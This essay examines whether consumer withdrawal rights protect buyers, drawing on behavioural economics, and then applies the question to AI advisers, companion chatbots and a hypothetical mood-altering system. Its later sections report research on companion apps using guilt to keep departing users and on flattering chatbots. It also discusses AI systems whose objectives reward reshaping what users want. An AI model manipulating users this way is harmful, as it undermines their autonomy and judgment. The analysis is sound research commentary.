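Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Of those who were hungry when they chose and would be hungry when they ate, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of those who were full both times. Of those who were hungry but would be full the next week, 42 per cent did, so they allowed for only about two thirds of the change in their appetite. These people had felt hungry and then full every day of their lives, so experience does not seem to prevent this error.

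Projection bias makes people buy too many durable goods, even though it is as likely to make them undervalue a product as overvalue it. Suppose a bread machine costs $100, will last for 100 loaves, and gives its owner an average of 90 cents' worth of pleasure per loaf. It is worth $90 to her, so she shouldn't buy it. One Saturday she is in the mood for baking and would value a loaf at $1.30. If *α* is 0.5, she predicts $1.10 per loaf, or $110 in total, and buys the machine. On a day when she didn't feel like baking, she would have predicted much less and not bought it, but she could still have bought it later. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a decision not to buy is reversible and a decision to buy usually isn't, so one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to cause a mistaken purchase.

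A withdrawal right makes a purchase reversible for a while. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a bread machine on Saturday. On Tuesday, she thinks it is worth only $90 to her, so she returns it if doing so costs her less than $10. Her judgment on Tuesday isn't necessarily better than her judgment on Saturday. But people are more likely to buy when they are unusually enthusiastic, so their enthusiasm over the following days is, on average, closer to normal.

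Catalogue orders provide some evidence from real purchases. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied orders for cold-weather items and estimated that if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the customer was 3.95 per cent more likely to return the item. Cold weather on the order date makes a coat seem more useful than it will be in a typical week, but has no bearing on whether it will fit. The effect is small. If 200 of every 1,000 coats normally came back (a round figure for illustration), a drop of that size would add about eight. Most people who order a coat on a freezing day are presumably still glad to have it later. Bonan et al. (2024) found that customers of an Italian online retailer bought more air conditioners and fewer dryers on hotter days.

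Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, studied health insurance that customers could cancel without charge during a cooling-off period. When daily air pollution was one standard deviation higher, 7.2 per cent more people bought a policy. If the air during the cooling-off period was one standard deviation cleaner than on the day of purchase, buyers were 4.0 per cent more likely to cancel. One day's smog is a poor reason to buy long-term health insurance, so these buyers' enthusiasm faded, and some of them then used their right to cancel.

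The insurance study also suggests that not every withdrawal corrects a mistake. A day of clear air is as poor a reason to cancel health insurance as a day of smog is to buy it, and some of the people who cancelled may have needed the policy. A mistaken cancellation does less harm when the buyer can order again. She can do that with a bread machine, but she may not be able to buy the insurance again if her health has got worse.

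### What she can learn, and who pays for it

A withdrawal period can also help a buyer who was calm when she ordered. In *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011) leave emotion out and model a trade-off between letting buyers learn about goods and protecting sellers from depreciation. The longer a buyer has a coat, the more she knows about it and the less the shop can resell it for. She probably learns most of what she needs to know in the first hour, when she tries it on, so this reasoning favors a short withdrawal period. They conclude that the right to withdraw makes sense at least as a default rule, which the parties can agree to change.

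How much a buyer can learn during the withdrawal period depends on the product. Eidenmüller (2011), in *Why Withdrawal Rights?*, uses economists' distinction between search, experience and credence goods. A buyer can judge a search good, such as loose fruit in a shop, by looking at it. She can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant dinner, only by using it. She can't judge a credence good even afterwards, and his examples are the services of doctors and lawyers. A right to withdraw adds nothing for the buyer of fruit and does little for the client of a bad lawyer, who will know no more about the quality of the advice after a fortnight than on the first day. Selling at a distance turns many search goods into experience goods, which is his main reason for accepting a right to withdraw from online purchases.

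Eidenmüller criticises Ben-Shahar and Posner for modelling only the buyer's uncertainty about the goods. He thinks a withdrawal right may also be justified when the buyer's preferences are distorted, either by the seller, as on the doorstep, or by the buyer herself, as may happen with timeshares, credit and life insurance. But he would grant the right only where its benefits clearly outweigh its costs, and he finds that European lawmakers have rarely made this comparison. He also rejects as untenable a proposed directive's claim that consumers are under psychological pressure even when they invited the salesman.

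The disagreement is partly about cost. *Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer et al., 2003) defends cooling-off periods as "asymmetric paternalism", which means greatly helping people who make mistakes while burdening everyone else little. Eidenmüller replies that in a competitive market sellers pass the cost of withdrawals on to all their customers, including those who never withdraw. He cites a figure from *Fairness Crowded Out by Law* (Borges and Irlenbusch, 2007) that 10 per cent of customers account for 40 per cent of withdrawals. Both sides can find support in the evidence. In Sovern's survey, more than four fifths of the American businesses that answered a question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little. Their costs are low largely because few of their customers use the right. An online clothes shop that takes back half of what it sends out has much higher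 costs to pass on.

### How owning makes it harder to let go

People put extra value on what they own, which psychologists and economists call the endowment effect. In an experiment by Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, people given a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 to part with it, while people without one would pay an average of $1.85. Prices like these may partly reflect bargaining habits, since sellers usually start high and buyers low. Knetsch (1989) avoided that problem by giving some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offering to swap it for the other item. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had. Among students who could choose between the two from the start, a little over half took the mug.

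People do not foresee how much ownership will affect them. Van Boven and his co-authors paid mug buyers to guess what owners would ask. The average guess was $4.39, so buyers anticipated only a little over half of the gap. Loewenstein and Adler (1995) showed people a mug and asked them to imagine owning it and state the price at which they would sell. When the same people later received the mug, they wanted significantly more. A shopper who orders a lamp because she can always send it back is also predicting how she will value something once she owns it. Loewenstein and colleagues write that people who fail to predict the endowment effect may make purchases with "a false sense of their reversibility". They add that this makes money-back guarantees cheaper for shops to offer.

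Economists disagree about how general the effect is. Plott and Zeiler (2005) found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs after giving people practice, anonymity and a thorough explanation of the pricing procedure. List (2003) let people at a sports-card show exchange one collectible for another and found that experienced dealers swapped freely, while ordinary visitors tended to keep what he gave them. The German shopper who orders a coat in three sizes resembles the dealers, since she never thinks of two of the coats as hers. Someone who buys one alarm system in her life has no such practice. Attachment therefore seems likely to matter more in doorstep sales than in online fashion, though nobody appears to have tested this directly.

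Research on shops' return policies fits this picture fairly well. In experiments on mail-order shopping, Wood (2001) found that a lenient policy made people readier to order but no more likely to send things back. She explained the result partly by the endowment effect. Ordering and keeping are separate decisions, and buyers make the second when they already have the goods. Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling (2016) combined the results of 21 papers and found that leniency increases purchases more than returns. Policies that gave customers more time were associated with fewer returns, so extending a legal deadline may not help people withdraw. Buyers may become attached to the goods, or they may put off returning them and then forget. Shops that allow more time may also sell better goods.

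Some evidence from Germany suggests that Wood's results may not carry over to statutory rights. Borges and Irlenbusch report that the share of goods returned rose drastically after a statutory right to withdraw came in, although most sellers had already accepted returns voluntarily. In their experiment, buyers seemed to treat a voluntary offer as a friendly act and exploited it less than a right the law had imposed on the seller. Wood's shoppers, too, may have kept things partly because the shop had been generous.

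Being able to change one's mind may also weaken attachment. In Gilbert and Ebert's (2002) *Decisions and Revisions*, photography students made two prints and gave one up. Some could swap the prints during the next few days, while others had to make a final choice at once. The students who could still swap ended up liking their print less, although people who predicted the outcome expected no such difference. Apparently people keep weighing up a choice until they can no longer change it, and then make the best of it. The study used one rather special kind of object, so the result calls for caution, but it suggests that the mug experiments may overstate attachment during a withdrawal period, because the mug owners had no deadline for giving the mug back. It also points to a drawback of long periods that the law does not address, which is that a buyer who would have been happy with her sofa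 may spend a fortnight doubting it.

### Gratitude and consistency

A salesman's behaviour can also make withdrawal harder. In *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, Hoeppner argues that a cooling-off period gives him a reason to behave this way, because he needs the buyer's consent to last until the deadline. Hoeppner expects sellers to rely on buyers' wish to repay favours and to act consistently with what they have already done. He predicts that too many people will sign and too few will cancel, and proposes that silence should count as withdrawal. This prediction is theoretical and draws on other people's experiments, few of which involved doorstep sales.

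One of those experiments shows how consistency might work. Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list their household products. Of the women asked without any preparation, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap by telephone a few days earlier. A third group had agreed to answer the questions but never did so, and 33 per cent of them accepted the visit, not significantly more than in the unprepared group. Doing even a trivial task seems to have mattered more than agreeing to do it. Sales organisations may have reached the same conclusion. Hoeppner notes that the psychologist Robert Cialdini found them responding to cooling-off laws by asking customers to fill out the sales agreement themselves.

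The evidence on gratitude is less favourable to Hoeppner's prediction. Burger and colleagues (1997) found that a small favour made students more willing to help the person who had done it a few minutes later, but not a week later. A salesman's free gift might therefore still influence a buyer who has three days to cancel, but have little effect by the end of Europe's 14-day period. The evidence on consistency is also weaker than it was. In a joint study by 39 laboratories published in 2024, people who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own views changed their attitudes no more than people who had less choice. This counts against the long-held theory that people who freely act against their own opinions change those opinions to match. It weakens one explanation of why a buyer would come to believe in a purchase just because she had signed for it, but it doesn't refute Freedman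 and Fraser, who measured behaviour rather than attitudes.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula can show how fading pressure and attachment combine. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured all of these quantities for one group of buyers. Suppose that *t* days after the sale, the buyer values her purchase at

*V*(*t*) = *b* + *h* × *e*^(−*t*/*τ*) + *a*

Here *b* is the value she would give the purchase in her settled judgment, and *h* is the extra value that sales pressure adds at the moment of signing. The time *τ* measures how slowly the pressure fades, with 37 per cent of it left after *τ* days. The last term, *a*, is attachment, which starts when she gets the goods. If *p* is the price and *k* is the exit cost, she withdraws when *V* is less than *p* − *k*, her gain from withdrawing.

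Suppose a product's price is 100 and a buyer's settled judgment of its worth is 70. Sales pressure initially adds 60, with a fading time of two days, and the exit cost is 10. At signing, the product seems worth 130, so she buys it. Withdrawing would return 90, the price minus the exit cost. On the third day, only about 13 points of pressure remain, so without attachment she values the product at about 83 and withdraws. With the same law, salesman and product, but 15 points of attachment from having it at home, she values it at about 98 and keeps it.

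| Day on which she decides | No attachment | Attachment of 15 | Attachment of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106, keeps | 121, keeps | 131, keeps |
| 3 | 83, withdraws | 98, keeps | 108, keeps |
| 7 | 72, withdraws | 87, withdraws | 97, keeps |
| 14 | 70, withdraws | 85, withdraws | 95, keeps |

Her value falls to 90 after a time of

*t* = *τ* × ln(*h* / (*p* − *k* − *b* − *a*))

which is about 2.2 days without attachment and 5.0 days with an attachment of 15. Connecticut's old one-day right would be too short for her in either case. The FTC's three days are enough only if she isn't attached, and the European Union's 14 days are enough in both, provided she thinks about the purchase again before they run out. A longer period also helps if the pressure fades slowly. With a fading time of ten days and no attachment, she would need 11 days.

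No extension will help if *b* + *a* is at least as large as *p* − *k*, because the formula then has no solution. In this example, that happens once attachment reaches 20. A high exit cost has the same effect. If the postage, time and embarrassment of withdrawing amount to 30, she gains only 70 by doing it, so she will keep a product she values at 70 even if the law gives her a year.

Reducing the exit cost can lead buyers to withdraw when giving them more time doesn't. Without any exit cost, the buyer with an attachment of 15 would withdraw on the third day, since 98 is less than 100, and the buyer with an attachment of 25 would eventually withdraw too. Borges and Irlenbusch found that small return costs only marginally affected buyers' withdrawals in their experiment. The model would predict this if few buyers were close to indifferent, because a small cost changes the decision only for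 people who would gain very little by withdrawing.

Attachment probably grows with use. If so, the timing of the decision matters as well as the length of the period. Suppose the goods arrive on the day of the sale and attachment rises by 2 a day from zero. The buyer's value drops below 90 just before the third day and climbs back above it just before the tenth. If she reconsiders on day 5, the product seems worth about 85 and she returns it. If she waits until day 14, it seems worth 98 and she keeps it. A fortnight gives her more chances to withdraw than three days would, but it also encourages her to put off the decision until she no longer wants to withdraw.

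The model leaves out learning, which would change *b* itself once the buyer has tried the product. It also leaves out the changes in mood that affected the insurance buyers. Someone whose settled valuation is 105 has made a good purchase, but she will return it on a gloomy day that lowers her valuation by 20.

Whether keeping the product is bad for the buyer depends on what attachment is. Loewenstein and colleagues note that Kahneman regarded the endowment effect as a bias, because people are more reluctant to part with an object than the pain of losing it warrants. If he is right, the buyer with an attachment of 25 is paying 100 for something worth 70 to her, and she would soon have forgotten it if she had returned it. But some attachment is a taste that develops with use, as it does for coffee, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that firms offer free trials partly because people fail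 to foresee such tastes. In that case the product is now worth 95 to her, and she is right to keep it rather than spend 10 to return it, though she would have been slightly better off never buying it. She keeps the product either way, so we can't tell from her decision which account is correct.

Habit-forming products are a harder case because the buyer's taste for them grows but may not make the buyer better off. Loewenstein and colleagues cite data on American high-school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15 per cent thought they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent were. Overconfidence about their willpower may explain part of the gap. A cooling-off period for a first packet of cigarettes would do little to protect people who expect to stop whenever they like.

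### How sellers respond

Supporters of cooling-off periods expected them to change the sales pitch as well as the buyer's decision. Senator Frank Moss told the FTC in 1971 that high-pressure tactics would lose their purpose once a purchase had to make as much sense after reflection as during the pitch. Loewenstein and colleagues similarly argue that if returns are costly for the seller, he will prefer to leave buyers in an average mood rather than an overexcited one. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) add in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* that a generous right to cancel makes a seller's advice more believable, because he has less to gain from recommending something unsuitable.

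Hoeppner's argument supports the opposite conclusion, and the model helps explain why both could be right. A three-day right makes raising *h*, the pressure at the moment of signing, less profitable if that pressure fades overnight. It makes raising *τ* or *a* more profitable, for example by leaving the buyer with a sense of obligation or by installing the product the same afternoon. The seller's choice presumably depends on the product. A water-softener company can install its machine that quickly, but a magazine salesman has little to install.

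Sellers can also change the price. In *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, Michel and Stenzel (2019) model a single firm whose customers are sometimes in the mood for its product and sometimes not. Suppose a treadmill is worth $120 to someone who feels like exercising and $40 to someone who doesn't. If buyers can return it, no one keeps a treadmill they regret, because they decide once they know how they feel. But the firm can then charge close to $120 and sell only to people who stay enthusiastic, so they gain almost nothing from the purchase.

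The alternative in Michel and Stenzel's model is a compulsory wait, after which the customer must confirm the order. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) compares such waits, which several American states impose on gun buyers, with rights to undo a purchase. The treadmill firm loses every customer whose enthusiasm fades before confirming, so it may cut its price and sell to everyone. Customers might then be better off than with a right of return, even though some would confirm a purchase they later regret. Michel and Stenzel find that neither policy is always better than the other and that neither always helps consumers. However, the firm in their model has no competitors, and a shop with a rival nearby would find it harder to raise the price of a treadmill to $120.

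## Whether a withdrawal period protects someone whose wishes an AI has changed

A buyer who returns a bread machine once her enthusiasm has worn off can do so because owning the machine has left her idea of a good purchase alone. A withdrawal right protects her if three assumptions hold:

1. The outside influence fades before the deadline.
2. The person who decides at the end judges by standards that the product did not set.
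3. Exit restores roughly the earlier position.

None of them holds perfectly for ordinary goods. Buyers grow attached to what they own, and the law does not restore the parties to their original positions once a service is finished. But they hold well enough for a vacuum cleaner to make the right to return it worth having.

These assumptions hold less well for some AI products than for others. An AI adviser answers questions, for example about mortgages. A companion chatbot talks to its user every evening as a friend would, and the user becomes attached to it. A hypothetical mood system directly raises both its user's mood and their wish to keep using it. Suppose a provider sells each with a 14-day right to withdraw.

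### An adviser that informs

A woman asks an AI adviser whether to refinance her mortgage, and it shows her that the fees would exceed the savings. The effect of this information doesn't fade, and it shouldn't. Sales pressure has to wear off because it distorts a buyer's judgment, but she can check the adviser's sums against the lender's figures. Her beliefs about the loan have changed, but she still wants to pay less, so on the fourteenth day of the withdrawal period she can judge the adviser by her own standards. She may find it hard to tell good advice from bad, as she would with a human lawyer. She can also leave easily, by stopping payment, and get back part of the fee. If she has signed a loan on bad advice, the loan has its own withdrawal rules.

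Some evidence suggests that practical use of a chatbot does not change people's wishes about human company. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a trial run with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the 28 days, 981 participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could choose both.

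| Topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |
| Their own choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |

An adviser that discusses only mortgages probably belongs in the top row, where almost nothing changed. A general-purpose chatbot belongs in the middle row, since most people talk to it about whatever comes up. The size of these changes is uncertain because the groups already differed noticeably at the start, perhaps because more people dropped out of some groups than others. The changes are also only in what people said, and nobody checked whom they later confided in.

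People may change their answer because they have learned something. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people describe an emotional experience in a five-minute text conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to the stranger. Those who had talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected. A withdrawal period exists partly to allow this kind of learning, as when a buyer tries on a coat and finds she likes it. But people would give the same answers if they had instead come to expect less of a listener.

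Flattery from an AI seems to change the standard by which people judge their relationships. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They spent no less time with others, and their friends presumably treated them no worse. But users of the flattering AI felt only 0.13 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points for users of the neutral one.

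The drop in satisfaction is small, but it is evidence against the assumption of independent standards. By the fourteenth day, an adviser that flatters its user may have changed how she rates both it and her friends. She would probably also keep it, since 54.6 per cent of 500 other participants chose to continue with the flattering style after trying all three without labels. Whether a product counts as an adviser therefore depends on how it behaves, not on what the provider calls it.

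### A companion that creates attachment

People may have good reasons to keep using companion chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, in one case about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion reported better well-being than students without it. A lonely man who lets his withdrawal period pass may do so because the companion helps him.

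Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of how an AI companion's influence develops, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1, a language model whose weights Meta has published, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and encouraged a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

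In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, much as a salesman's charm can wear off. But attachment grew. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Those who had used a warm version for four weeks were also more eager to have an AI companion in future, though a single conversation had no clear effect a month later. Four weeks with a warm version made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health.

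In these results, as with the buyer who took the vacuum cleaner home, initial appeal faded while attachment grew. A 14-day deadline would fall after about ten of the twenty sessions, which is a reasonable time to decide because some of the novelty had gone and the sadness had not yet peaked. The warmest version also produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, so more effort by the provider does not always increase attachment.

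Kirk and colleagues classify 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more over time while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependence. This percentage alone is weak evidence, because about a quarter of participants would have fallen into the same group if their scores had changed at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For warm versions combined with emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. A withdrawal right serves such people badly, because they become less willing to leave as they enjoy the product less.

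Other work suggests milder effects. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study of 89 people who were encouraged to use a general chatbot socially for ten minutes a day. They grew more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Researchers know little about what happens over years. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) notes that they have mostly relied on one-off surveys, short experiments and users' recollections.

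Companion apps can also interfere when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports on 1,200 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user of one of six popular apps and ended by saying goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used guilt, hints of something left unsaid, or similar tactics to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never used these tactics, so providers can evidently avoid them.

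To test such replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. After a plain goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After a reply hinting that the companion had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They were curious, but did not expect more enjoyment from continuing. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants answered a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in over 40 per cent they did so politely or softened their answer, much like the householders who could not bring themselves to ask a salesman to leave.

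These participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and staying 82 seconds longer is different from keeping an unwanted subscription. The experiment gives clearer evidence of an obstacle to leaving than of a changed wish. It suggests that a provider should not let the companion handle a cancellation. In a further experiment, clingy and coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, but hinting at something unsaid did not. Users may therefore not resent that tactic, even though it keeps them longest.

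### What leaving restores

A subscriber who withdraws from a companion service gets a partial refund, but friends he stopped calling may no longer have time for him. Experiments could test whether he recovers his earlier state of mind, and one recent trial comes close to answering that question.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty assistants. Most used AI mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The decline in loneliness was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer.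 So some effects of using AI, even for practical purposes, appear to reverse when people stop.

The trial also kept people away from the influence for two weeks, as a cooling-off period is supposed to. Afterwards they said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference. They may have sensibly decided that AI's usefulness outweighed a little loneliness, or slipped back into a habit. The sample also excludes people too attached to AI to stop for $40 a week, and only 442 participants answered the later survey.

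In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, with GPT-5, without letting users decide whether to leave the older model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13 per cent a dependence on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

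OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users continued to protest. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Many were about issues other than access, such as changes in the model's behaviour while it was still available.

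The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users, so we can't tell from them how common such attachment was. But they show that losing a chatbot can leave someone grieving, and so worse off than before he used it, at least for a while. Lai also summarises research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Its users spoke of departure and death and sometimes tried to recreate their companion on another service. Someone who chooses to withdraw presumably suffers less than someone whose companion disappears without warning. But if he expects to grieve, that grief is a reason to stay, and no refund rule reduces it.

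### A lasting shift in settled judgment

Nobody has demonstrated a product like the mood system, which reliably makes its users want to keep it, whatever they wanted before. The chatbots in these trials changed people's answers by modest amounts, and most participants still preferred to confide in humans. The mood system is a hypothetical case for examining what a withdrawal right would be worth if someone built such a product.

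The illustrative formula for a buyer's valuation needs one more term, *d*, for a lasting shift in her settled judgment:

*V*(*t*) = *b* + *d* + *h* × *e*^(−*t*/*τ*) + *a*

The other terms are the same as before. Suppose *b*, what the system is worth by her earlier standards, is 70 and *d* is 40, and leave attachment out. Once the pressure has gone, she values the system, which cost 100, at 110. She won't withdraw on day 14, or on day 365 if the law gives her a year. Reducing the exit cost to zero doesn't change this, since she would get back 100 for something she now values at 110.

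Smaller shifts leave some room for the law to help. The table uses the same fading sales pressure as before.

| Lasting shift *d* | Value once the pressure has gone | First withdraws, exit cost of 10 | First withdraws, no exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | After 2.2 days | After 1.4 days |
| 10 | 80 | After 3.6 days | After 2.2 days |
| 20 | 90 | Never | After 3.6 days |
| 30 | 100 | Never | Never |
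| 40 | 110 | Never | Never |

By her earlier standards, she has lost 30 in every row. In general, she never withdraws if *d* is at least *p* − *k* − *b* − *a*, where *p* is the price and *k* is the exit cost. A provider that can make *d* large enough can therefore keep its customers without hiding the cancel button.

If the shift in her wishes builds up gradually, as attachment does with use, there is only a short time in which she would still withdraw. If the shift, *d*, grows by 4 a day until it reaches 40, and leaving costs nothing, she would withdraw on day 5 but not on day 14. This pattern may be more realistic for an AI companion, since sadness at parting grew over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

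In the calculation, *d* works exactly like attachment. But an owner who gives up a mug soon stops missing it, while someone whose standards have shifted would go on thinking she should have kept the mood system.

As with attachment, her decision to keep the system doesn't show whether the shift is good for her. If 35 of the 40 points are a real improvement in her life and 5 are only a stronger wish to continue, she has paid 100 for something worth 105. If the proportions are reversed, it is worth only 75. The results on wanting and liking suggest that the wish to continue and the real improvement can differ at least a little in practice.

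### Whose judgment should count

The mood system is a bad purchase by the standards the user held when she paid, but a good one by the standards she holds on day 14. A withdrawal right implicitly gives priority to the later judgment, because only the user as she is on day 14 can exercise it.

The best reason to side with the earlier self is that the provider did not shape her standards. If later approval were enough, a company could justify any change by also making her approve of it. Philosophers have long worried about a similar problem, adaptive preferences, in which people adjust their wishes to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were concerned that people can learn to be content with deprivation, which makes their contentment poor evidence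 that they are well off. The restless employee whom an AI system reconciles to his job is in much the same position, since his new contentment would not improve low pay or unsafe conditions.

But the earlier self may not know what she is judging. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires say they are delighted, but she can't know what it is like until she becomes one, and that will change what she cares about. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. On this view, a person can't choose rationally just by imagining how each life would feel and picking the better one, though she may decide that she wants to discover who she would become. The argument weakens the earlier self's claim to know best, but it doesn't make the vampires' testimony reliable, since the bite may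 have produced their delight. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later raised the same problem for policies that try to make people better off as judged by themselves, because some policies change the standards people use to judge.

The later self has claims too, because she will live with the decision and knows what the product is like. Holding her to wishes she no longer has may seem as arbitrary as holding a 40-year-old to the ambitions she had at 15. In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argues that a preference shaped by circumstances can still be worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of it separates good cases from bad. A climber who loses the use of his legs and comes to love painting has no reason to distrust his new passion. This test works when circumstances shaped his preference without affecting his ability to appraise it, but it fails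 for the mood system if the system also produces the favourable appraisal.

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) gives weight to both. He treats someone whose values change over time somewhat like a group whose members disagree, and combines their values in a weighted average. If the earlier self has weight *w*, the mood system is worth

70 × *w* + 110 × (1 − *w*)

which is at least 100 only if *w* is 0.25 or less. So the purchase counts as good if the earlier self gets no more than a quarter of the say. This makes the disagreement precise, but someone still has to choose *w*, and if the user chooses it on day 14, the system may have influenced that choice as well.

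### Systems that influence the preferences they serve

Developers of AI systems face this dispute in their own work, because they train systems to satisfy people's preferences and the systems can change those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the usual mathematics ignores the problem. It represents what a person wants as one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. They replace it with a model in which the scores depend on the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each step has two parts:

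- The AI takes an action *a* when the world is in state *s* and the person is in state *θ*. The probability of what follows is *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), so the action can change the person as well as the world.
- The outcome receives the score *R*_*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which may differ from the score the same person would give in another state.

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could end up in. In one of their examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would score this at −100, but once converted, he would score each further round at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that adds up his scores as they come loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in each round after that. Over three rounds, it therefore gets the most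 approval by converting him, even without any ill will.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Changing the person early can pay off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
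| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early wishes and make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed on how their wishes develop | It often leaves the AI with little it may do |
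| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | The person in one state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that state |
| ParetoUD | The person in every state they could reach | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A withdrawal right resembles final reward because the person decides at the end of the period. A provider that trained its system to minimise withdrawals would be optimising something very close to final reward, which Carroll and colleagues consider even more open to manipulation than real-time reward.

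Relying on the earlier self also has a problem, illustrated by Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system faithful to his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though it made him unhappy.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, is the cautious one. It first requires that the person, in every state they could reach, would consider the AI's conduct at least as good as having no AI. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved for one state without making it worse for another. In the mood system example, the user's earlier self counts the purchase as a loss of 30 and her later self counts it as a gain of 10, so the sale fails. It would pass if the system had been worth 105 to her from the start. This is a sensible standard for a product that changes its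 users, but it lets the person veto a policy from any state they could reach, including a foolish one. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

### Education and treatment

Good teaching changes what students want to read, and successful treatment for depression restores a patient's wish to get up in the morning. If a product's influence on the user's wishes made later approval worthless, the gratitude of these students and patients would be worthless too. This is a serious objection, and Carroll and colleagues accept its premise that influence can be good, since influencing users is the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They also point out that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome and unwelcome influence, so we can't tell from the formula for Bob whether he is watching conspiracy videos or attending a course.

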